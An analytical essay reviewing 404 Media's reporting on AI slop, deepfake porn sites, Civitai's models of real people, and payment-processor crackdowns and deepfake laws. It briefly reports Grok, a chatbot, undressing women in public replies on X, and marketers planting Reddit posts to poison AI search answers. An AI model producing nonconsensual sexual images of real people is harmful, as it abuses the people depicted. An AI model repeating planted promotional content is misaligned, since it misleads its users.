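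Before generative AI, librarians were already used to filtering out "vendor slurry", their name for the low-quality books that arrive when a service takes titles from many publishers. Maiberg said the difference now is that such books are "so much easier to produce". That explains the library problem better than venture capital, which he used to explain Doublespeed eight months later.

His reporting had an effect. In an email to librarians on 10 February, which 404 Media obtained, Hoopla promised to do more about low-quality AI books. Ten days later, *Hoopla Removes Summary Titles, AI-Generated Content* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that the company had removed some publishers and authors.

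Google's AI answers aren't slop in the usual sense, because Google generates them in response to questions and doesn't publish them in bulk to catch attention. Koebler explained them in 404 Media's *Google Somehow Got Even More Shit*, from May 2024, after Google had told people to put glue on pizza. Maiberg's part of the episode was about a study by a Google researcher, which the episode notes summarise as showing that AI had become a leading vector of disinformation. Other people can profit from Google's answers, though. 404 Media's *How Brands Use Reddit to Poison AI Search*, from 2026, describes marketing companies that plant mentions of their clients on Reddit so that AI tools will repeat them.

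The flower listings are closer to plain fraud. In the July 2026 episode Maiberg described thousands of listings on eBay, Etsy and Amazon for seeds of plants that don't exist, such as flowers shaped like cat heads. Others exaggerate real plants, such as the teddy bear sunflower, which sellers show in purple and blue and twice the size of an old woman standing beside it. One eBay listing for impossibly colourful roses showed more than 37,000 sales. Maiberg suspected that many of the five-star reviews on Etsy were fake. The one-star reviews, from people who received dead seeds or the wrong plant, were more convincing.

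He also warned that buyers might plant an invasive species and cause "trouble for generations". The evidence for that is thin. The botanists he approached didn't want to comment on seeds they hadn't examined, and he was reasoning from an earlier scam, in which Amazon sellers mailed strangers seeds they hadn't ordered to write fake reviews. Three states had warned people not to plant those seeds. The risk is plausible, but someone would need to buy and identify the seeds to confirm it.

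eBay's response is revealing about what platforms object to. It allows AI-generated pictures of products as long as they resemble what the buyer will get. The company was drawing a line against deception, and a generated picture of an ordinary red rose is on the right side of it.

### "Peak AI slop"

Maiberg suggested in August 2026 that peak slop might be near, having just read that Spotify would tag AI-generated artists and stop promoting them. He explained in *Behind the Blog* that he meant the point at which people, "and more importantly platforms", start to reject the material, rather than a peak in quantity. Platforms could detect it and limit its spread. People would reject it through what they click and how long they stay on a page, which recommendation algorithms use as signs of what they like.

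This is a sensible way to define the peak, since making more slop costs almost nothing and the total may never fall. By this definition, the peak could pass while uploads keep rising, so counting uploads can't show whether it has.

Play counts would be better evidence, but they would reflect platforms' decisions more than listeners' tastes. Once a music service stops recommending AI songs, its listeners seldom come across them, so few plays may only mean that the songs are hard to find. Stronger evidence would be that listeners who did come across AI songs skipped them.

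Listeners' dislike of AI music also can't deter everyone who uploads it, because someone who uses bots to play their own tracks doesn't need an audience. Only the platform can stop them, by refusing to pay.

Judging by Maiberg's own reporting, Spotify still had a long way to go. His July 2025 article for 404 Media, *Spotify Is Publishing AI Tracks of Dead Artists*, explained how generated songs were appearing on what looked like the official pages of musicians who had died long before. In September 2026, a month after the entry on peak slop, he wrote in *Behind the Blog* that whenever he looks into the subject he is "shocked by how prevalent the issue is". This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier entry, because he had ruled out quantity as the test. But if anyone can find hundreds of fakes by clicking around, the platforms are not yet rejecting them.

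Spotify's August policy may not cover the fake tracks that shocked Maiberg. A tag on AI-generated artists works when the artist is invented, but these tracks carry the names of real musicians, who shouldn't get the tag. Fans who play them are looking for the musicians' own work, and an algorithm that learns from clicks would count those plays as approval.

Spotify also has a use for cheap music, whoever makes it. In 2025 a reporter told NPR that the company already padded its playlists with background tracks that production companies make in bulk. Spotify replied in a statement that "there is a demand for music to suit certain occasions or activities" (Michigan Public, 2025). It was defending licensed music, not AI fakes, but a listener who wants quiet music to work to may not care who or what composed it.

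Rejection of AI slop has gone furthest where people choose the material themselves. Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned AI-generated content in 2026, as Maiberg discussed in 404 Media's *Wildlife Cops Are Searching AI Cameras for ICE*. Hoopla acted when librarians, its paying customers, complained. Instagram has no volunteers who must clean up or customers who pay by the item. *AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions* (Torpey, October 2026) described "Tiffany Sloane", an AI comedian who had gained 360,000 followers in three weeks. A partner at a16z called the account "a genius OnlyFans marketing hack".

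Comedians said that accounts like this one had taken their sets and substituted a different performer. If so, viewers were laughing at jokes written by humans, and their engagement would have boosted the copy in Instagram's algorithm.

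## Deepfakes, from one forum to common use

Deepfakes started with the same kind of substitution, but they put the faces of people who had never agreed to appear onto porn actors. Maiberg and Cole discussed the history in May 2025, in the subscribers-only segment of 404 Media's *The Trump Admin's Signal Clone Was Hacked*. Mr. Deepfakes, the biggest site for such videos, had just shut down.

Maiberg began with a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted face-swapped videos and told others how to make them. A Reddit forum soon filled with people trying to make such videos more quickly and convincingly. Reddit banned the forum in early 2018, along with some much older forums for other nonconsensual pornography. The community scattered, and its most active members moved to the site Mr. Deepfakes, which launched that year. Cole said the site had 43,000 videos and 1.5 billion views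 at its peak, and that some customers paid as much as $1,500 for a video of a person they chose.

Maiberg thought the forums on Mr. Deepfakes did more lasting damage than its front page, which looked like Pornhub's. Anonymous programmers on the forums, many from Russia, compared methods and built DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program they released on the code-sharing site GitHub. Maiberg had written about the program in 2022, after a special effects artist used it to put Tom Cruise's face on an impersonator in a series of viral videos. The research paper that introduced DeepFaceLab credited Mr. Deepfakes alongside academics at a Chinese university. When Maiberg asked the academics why, they told him that the site had provided the space to develop the software.

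Cox had recently reported on romance scammers who change their faces live on video calls. Maiberg said that a popular program for doing this was an offshoot of DeepFaceLab, and that the same people had developed it in a Telegram channel that grew out of Mr. Deepfakes. Cox hadn't known that when he wrote the story.

### Who goes through the gate first

Maiberg argues that people who want nonconsensual AI porn (AI-generated sexual images or video of real people, made without their consent) do the difficult early work on the tools. Other people then copy the tools, make them easier to use and find new uses for them. "Somebody goes through the gate first," he said. By then, closing the original site removes its videos but does not end the practice.

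The credit in the research paper is unusually good evidence for the first step, since academics have good reason not to thank a porn site. But the software might have been developed without the forum. Film studios also wanted convincing face replacement, and someone else might have released a free version a year or two later.

The link between the porn tools and fraud is also looser than direct descent. On the earlier episode about Cox's story, Maiberg said that live face-swapping had "always been developed in parallel" with the porn tools and had long been primitive. The two accounts are compatible if one community worked on both. But scammers now have their own suppliers. For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, in May 2026, Cox tested Haotian AI, a Chinese program that put his face on someone else during a Microsoft Teams call. It had earned its makers more than $4 million, according to the extract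 in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. A business of that size can pay for its own development, wherever its methods first came from.

Maiberg's account of the forum is convincing for 2018 to 2022, but by 2025 abusers no longer had to develop the technology themselves. He made the most important qualification himself, saying that DeepFaceLab was by far the most popular deepfake tool until about 2023, when generative AI changed the field. In spring 2025 he reported on a Telegram bot that 100,000 people were using to make sexual videos of real people. The bot relied on an open video model released only the month before. A general-purpose developer had done the difficult work, and the abusers needed only weeks to adapt it.

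### "Too little, too late"

Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media whom 404 Media often consults, said it was good that Mr. Deepfakes had gone but that the closure was "too little, too late". Maiberg agreed, and said the site had "aged out" before it closed. Making deepfakes had become more popular since the site opened, and its most advanced users had moved to Telegram. As far as he could tell, the copies hosted on the site were not coming back, though many of the videos had spread elsewhere.

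The date matters a great deal to this argument because closing the forum in 2019 would have broken up the group that was building the main tool. By 2025, closing it could only take down videos. That still helps the people in them more than "too little" suggests, because a stranger searching for their names would have had one fewer place to find the videos.

According to a notice on the site, it closed because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn for good and data had been lost. As far as the public knows, nobody made a considered decision to close it. Cole speculated that the provider might have left because it feared the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual intimate images that Congress had just passed.

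Cole put more weight on demand. She said that people want to make this material and feel comfortable doing so openly, and that the problem "was never really about the platforms or the tools." She expected the regulars to regroup, particularly those who had been paying their rent with the material, but thought some others would get bored without their forum.

The two views lead to different remedies. If a few sites and programs enable most deepfakes, as Maiberg thinks, finding them early and cutting them off makes sense. If demand is the problem, each closure delays it for a while, and the longer-term answer is to change what people think they can get away with. That could mean prosecuting makers, teaching teenagers about consent, or removing the anonymity that operators rely on. In *Behind the Blog*, Cole praised Bellingcat, the CBC and two Danish publications for tracking down the man behind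 Mr. Deepfakes through cryptocurrency payments, usernames and IP data.

But demand also depends on the tools. Few people will spend $1,500 on a fake video of someone they know, but far more will try a free app out of spite or curiosity. Cole said that middle schoolers were now making deepfakes on their phones. Maiberg and Koebler had investigated a case at a high school and obtained the police report, which they discussed on 404 Media's *A Deepfake Nightmare + Vibrator Malware*. According to the episode notes, "we're simply not ready for what deepfakes will mean for ordinary people". In a school the makers are children too, so prosecution is a poor main remedy. Keeping the app out of the app store would probably prevent more harm.

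By early 2026 the abuse had spread well beyond specialist forums. In January, on 404 Media's *Here's What Palantir Is Really Building*, Maiberg described AI influencers on Instagram who posted fake sex-tape-style photos of themselves with celebrities. In February, Cole told listeners about harassers who had made nude AI images of a woman and used the images to open an OnlyFans account.

### Civitai, the "Jenga piece"

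When 404 Media launched, Maiberg looked for the part of this trade whose removal would most damage the rest. He settled on Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models. Its users upload models they have tuned to reproduce a style, a sexual act or a particular person. Civitai allowed pornographic models and models of real people, and banned only combining the two. Users combined them elsewhere, so the company could truthfully say it prohibited nonconsensual porn while hosting the models people needed to make it.

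The bounties of November 2023 made that defence harder to accept, because users could now commission a model of a named person, much as customers of Mr. Deepfakes had commissioned videos. A host can say it doesn't know what every upload is for, but a site that invites requests for models of named people has much less excuse. The founders discussed the bounties and a16z's investment on 404 Media's *Venture Capitalists a16z Fund Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn*.

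By May 2025 Maiberg was calling Andreessen Horowitz "very culpable". He told 404 Media's listeners that Civitai's financial report from that January showed it spending more on computing than it earned from users, and he argued that Andreessen Horowitz had covered the difference. Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, told him that the company had since been roughly breaking even.

Maiberg is right that a loss-making site needs someone else's money, but a16z was not the only source. It led a $5.1 million round in 2023, so other investors contributed, and users were paying too. Responsibility also depends on what an investor knew and what it could change. After November 2023 a16z almost certainly knew about the problem, but Maiberg offered no evidence about what a16z said to the company in private. He expected a16z not to invest again.

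Maiberg and Civitai also argued for a long time about how much of the site's content was porn. Maier claimed in December 2023 that less than 20% of posted content was PG-13 or above. A University of Zurich researcher later sent Maiberg data on more than 40 million images, and Maiberg described the data on the 404 Media Podcast in July 2025. By October 2023, 56% of the images had a "not safe for work" tag or stronger, and by the end of 2024 about 90% of the content was adult. Those are Civitai's own tags, and people who want to avoid moderators have a reason not to use them. The figures refute Maier's claim, but they don't measure abuse, since most of the porn could have been of invented people.

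In December 2023 Maiberg obtained internal messages from OctoML, the company that supplied Civitai's computing power, and explained them on 404 Media's *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images*. OctoML's staff feared that some of the images they were generating "could be categorized as child pornography". The following spring he and Cole argued in an article, and then on 404 Media's podcast, that AI-generated child abuse imagery is not a victimless crime. There is obviously a victim when the picture has a real child's face, but a picture of no identifiable child can also have victims if the model learned from photographs of real abuse, or if someone uses the picture to persuade a child that such acts are normal.

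Writing about adults in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind*, Cole said that a face-swapped video has at least two victims, because it also uses the body of a performer, almost always a porn worker, whose face the software has covered.

### The forecast of an overcorrection

Maiberg and Cole made their main prediction early in 2024, after AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift had drawn millions of views on Twitter. In 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*, they wrote that such images would not stop "until something far worse happens". In a passage highlighted by Nieman Lab (2024), they blamed start-ups "flush with cash from venture capitalists" for releasing tools before testing how people could abuse them. In 404 Media's *This is It. The Deepfake Reckoning*, they then discussed a possible clampdown by AI and social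 media companies that might go too far and affect everyone.

Maiberg was blunter in *Behind the Blog* that January, writing that abuse would continue until the makers of AI tools took safeguards seriously or were forced to by regulators or Swift's fans. He was sure this would happen, because the people who run these companies "buckle" under public scrutiny.

After Maiberg's December 2023 story, OctoML began blocking sexual prompts, but Civitai resisted and looked for another supplier, as he reported in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Payment processors, which handle card payments for websites, pressured Civitai into bigger changes in spring 2025. Maiberg hadn't named these companies in the column. Civitai first banned some kinds of extreme content, but it still lost card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate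 AI Porn, Cut Off*. It then banned every model of a real person.

Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, as Maiberg noted in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. None of the payment companies he contacted would confirm making the demand, so he said on the podcast that their reasons were "impossible to say". His own reporting, which had exposed most of the harm, may well have influenced them. The clampdown came without the single, far worse event that he and Cole had expected.

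It had a large effect. The Zurich researchers found that more than 50,000 models of real people had disappeared. Maiberg took this to mean that "tens of thousands of people" had models of their own, which doesn't follow, because celebrities often had several each. Users had rushed to save copies, and by July he had found at least 5,000 of the models, about a tenth of the total, on Hugging Face. Those were probably the most popular ones, and other copies surely survive on private computers, but little-known streamers whose models nobody saved are better off.

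Others planned to move to Tensor.Art, a near-copy of Civitai that had offered a tool for importing models. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted porn and models of celebrities, again because of payment processors. Maiberg didn't expect any of this to end the practice, since people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but he thought each removal left things "slightly not as bad as it used to be".

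Civitai's ban went too far in that it removed all models of real people, including those used for satire and harmless fan art. Tensor.Art restricted porn that depicted nobody real. The clearest overreach affected video games rather than AI products. That same month, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid thousands of games under payment companies' unpublished rules, as Engadget's *VILE* reported.

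This only partly supports Maiberg and Cole's forecast. They foresaw the overcorrection, but deepfakes didn't cause it, and much of it came from an older dispute about porn. The campaign against the games came from Collective Shout, an anti-porn group that relied on tags written by users, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. Payment companies were restricting lawful sexual material long before generative AI.

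The laws are a better test of whether the response to deepfakes themselves was too strong. 404 Media reported that almost every US state had its own deepfakes law by September 2025. Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. In *The Legal Fallout of New Online Takedown Powers*, Greeno (2025) welcomed the act as a major step but argued that its ambiguous wording and narrow exceptions could deter lawful speech.

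Trump gave critics a more immediate reason to worry when he said that he would use the law for himself, claiming that nobody gets treated worse online. Indicator's *The real problem with the Take It Down Act* quotes Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, who wrote in response that Congress was "building a censorship machine". Koebler, too, hoped on a 404 Media comment show that Trump wouldn't sign the bill. Maiberg didn't join in, so the objection is Koebler's. It is also a fear about how officials might use the law. An actual wrongful removal would be stronger evidence.

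The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Three days of enforcement is too little to show whether it works. In principle, it is less likely to overcorrect than a ban on adult content, because an app for undressing people in photographs has hardly any lawful use. It also suits Maiberg's account of the problem better than the American law does, because it targets the tools, whereas a takedown request deals with one image after someone has published it, and the person in the image usually has to find it first.

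### Payment companies as censors

Maiberg was uneasy about pressure from payment processors even when it produced a result he wanted. In 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, he called them "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily make available online. About two weeks later, when Itch.io hid much of its adult catalogue from search, he explained where he thought the processors had gone wrong.

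In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Maiberg separated three cases. People had used the models on Civitai to harm real people. The "rape and incest" games on Steam were exploitative and had few defenders, but they "did not actively harm any specific person". People would passionately defend some of the works on Itch.io, which he called "collateral damage". His interviewee Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's Game Center, gave the example of *Consume Me*, a student's prize-winning autobiographical game about eating disorders. Itch.io hid it because its maker had marked it as sensitive.

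Maiberg's starting example is the strongest case for payment pressure. Nearly two years of his reporting, Civitai's own rules and a nervous cloud supplier had not gotten the models of real people taken down. Unlike any takedown law, the loss of Civitai's card processor got them removed within days, including models of people who didn't know the models existed and so could never have filed a complaint.

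The same speed is dangerous when the target is lawful. Clark complained of an "extralegal mess with no accountability or transparency", and Maiberg told her that the processors didn't seem to want to negotiate. Cole, who has covered the problem for years, said on the July podcast that banks end up as "moral arbiters for porn" because they don't want to spend time distinguishing consensual work from abuse. Porn performers are harmed when someone puts another face on their bodies, and again when the response to deepfakes cuts off their income.

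A rule based on Maiberg's question, whether the material harms a specific person, would be much better than one based on whether it is sexual. It would have removed the Civitai models that people used for abuse and left *Consume Me* alone. A payment company could apply it to models of real people by requiring the site to show that each person had agreed. The company could also publish the rule, hear appeals and restore service to sites that comply. Civitai still had no card processor in July, two months after the ban, so other sites had little reason to follow its example. A later post, apparently from Civitai, implies that it eventually got standard payment processing.

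Even a good rule would affect only businesses that depend on card payments and are small enough to pressure. The month Civitai gave in, 404 Media published Maiberg's story about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which was undressing women in public replies on X. Visa would lose little by dropping Civitai, but Musk's company is a much bigger customer. And people who have already downloaded a model don't need a card to run it.
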